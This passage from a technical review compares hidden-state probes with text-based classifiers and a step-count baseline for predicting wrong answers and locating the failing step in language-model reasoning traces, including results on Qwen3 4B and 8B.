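Some of the probe's success comes from recognising hard questions. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question, such as its length and the number of rules, had an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.683 for the hidden states alone. Using everything together gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for the gain just includes zero.

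To hold difficulty fixed, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe gave the right answer a higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. The word-frequency classifier did so in 75%, so again the text alone was enough to match the probe. Both may have been detecting that wrong answers tend to come earlier. In a larger group of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in 78%. The probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the rest.

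On grade-school mathematics problems, the same within-question test gave 53%, which is consistent with chance. The positive results come from one small model and one kind of puzzle. They still set a useful standard for pooling. A rule for choosing tokens should beat both the plain mean and a good reader of the text, and Kirin's experiment suggests that the reader may be harder to beat.

### Finding the step that went wrong

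If hidden states showed where reasoning fails, a detector could pool the tokens at that point instead of using uncertainty to find it. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the failing step in much longer reasoning than Lu and colleagues used. They sampled 144,000 traces of up to 16,000 tokens from each of two models, Qwen3 4B and 8B, on hard mathematics problems, and divided the traces into steps of at least 400 tokens.

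They defined the failing step by how often the model could still reach the correct answer afterward, without judging whether the step itself was valid. From selected points in each wrong trace, they had the model finish the problem 8 or 16 more times and recorded the share of correct answers. The failing step is the first one after which that share stays at or below 0.1. If the shares after five successive steps are 0.75, 0, 0.25, 0 and 0, the failing step is the fourth rather than the second, because the share rises to 0.25 after the third.

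About 39% of the 4B model's wrong traces had such a step. In another 56%, the model had almost no chance of reaching the right answer from the start, and in the remaining 5%, it could still have reached it at the end.

A probe that read one hidden state per step predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked or reversed its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand to require.

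At a threshold of 0.5, the 8B probe accepted 81% of the wrong traces that had a failing step, a problem the AUROC does not show. Most traces in the data were correct, so a probe can be well calibrated overall and still give most wrong ones a score above 0.5.

To judge whether a probe could find the failing step, they compared it with a rule that uses only the number of steps, L. If the first step is number 0, the rule predicts

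t = round(f · (L − 1))

where f is a fraction fitted on other problems. Failing steps tend to come late, with a median position about 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model, so guessing a late step works fairly well. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the right one.

| Predictor | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Length rule, for the probe trained on failing steps | 0.469 | – |
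| Probe trained on failing steps | 0.463 | – |
| Length rule, for the probes trained on recovery rates | 0.481 | 0.503 |
| Probe trained on recovery rates | 0.364 | 0.429 |
| The same, with uncertainty statistics added | 0.340 | 0.405 |

The length rule appears twice because the comparisons use different test traces. The probe trained directly on failing steps never beat the length rule in ten runs. The probe in the last two rows was trained to predict the share of correct continuations at each step. Adding the entropy of the next token and four related statistics didn't help this probe find the failing step, and its average score was slightly lower with them.

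This counts against using uncertainty to locate failures, but the test was narrow. The probes read one token from each step of 400 tokens or more, and an alignment error placed many of those readings too early. For about half the traces, the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier step. Pooling the tokens within each step, weighted by surprisal or equally, would have used far more of the reasoning.

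Subhnil and colleagues think noise in the labels mattered more. Two rounds of labelling, with different numbers of continuations, gave different failure types for 84 of 815 traces. Averaging five probes trained on failing steps beat the length rule, which counts steps, by 0.026 under one training setup. Under the other, the gain was smaller and its confidence interval included zero. The hidden states may therefore contain some information about where the reasoning failed, but too little for a single one of these probes to beat the length rule.
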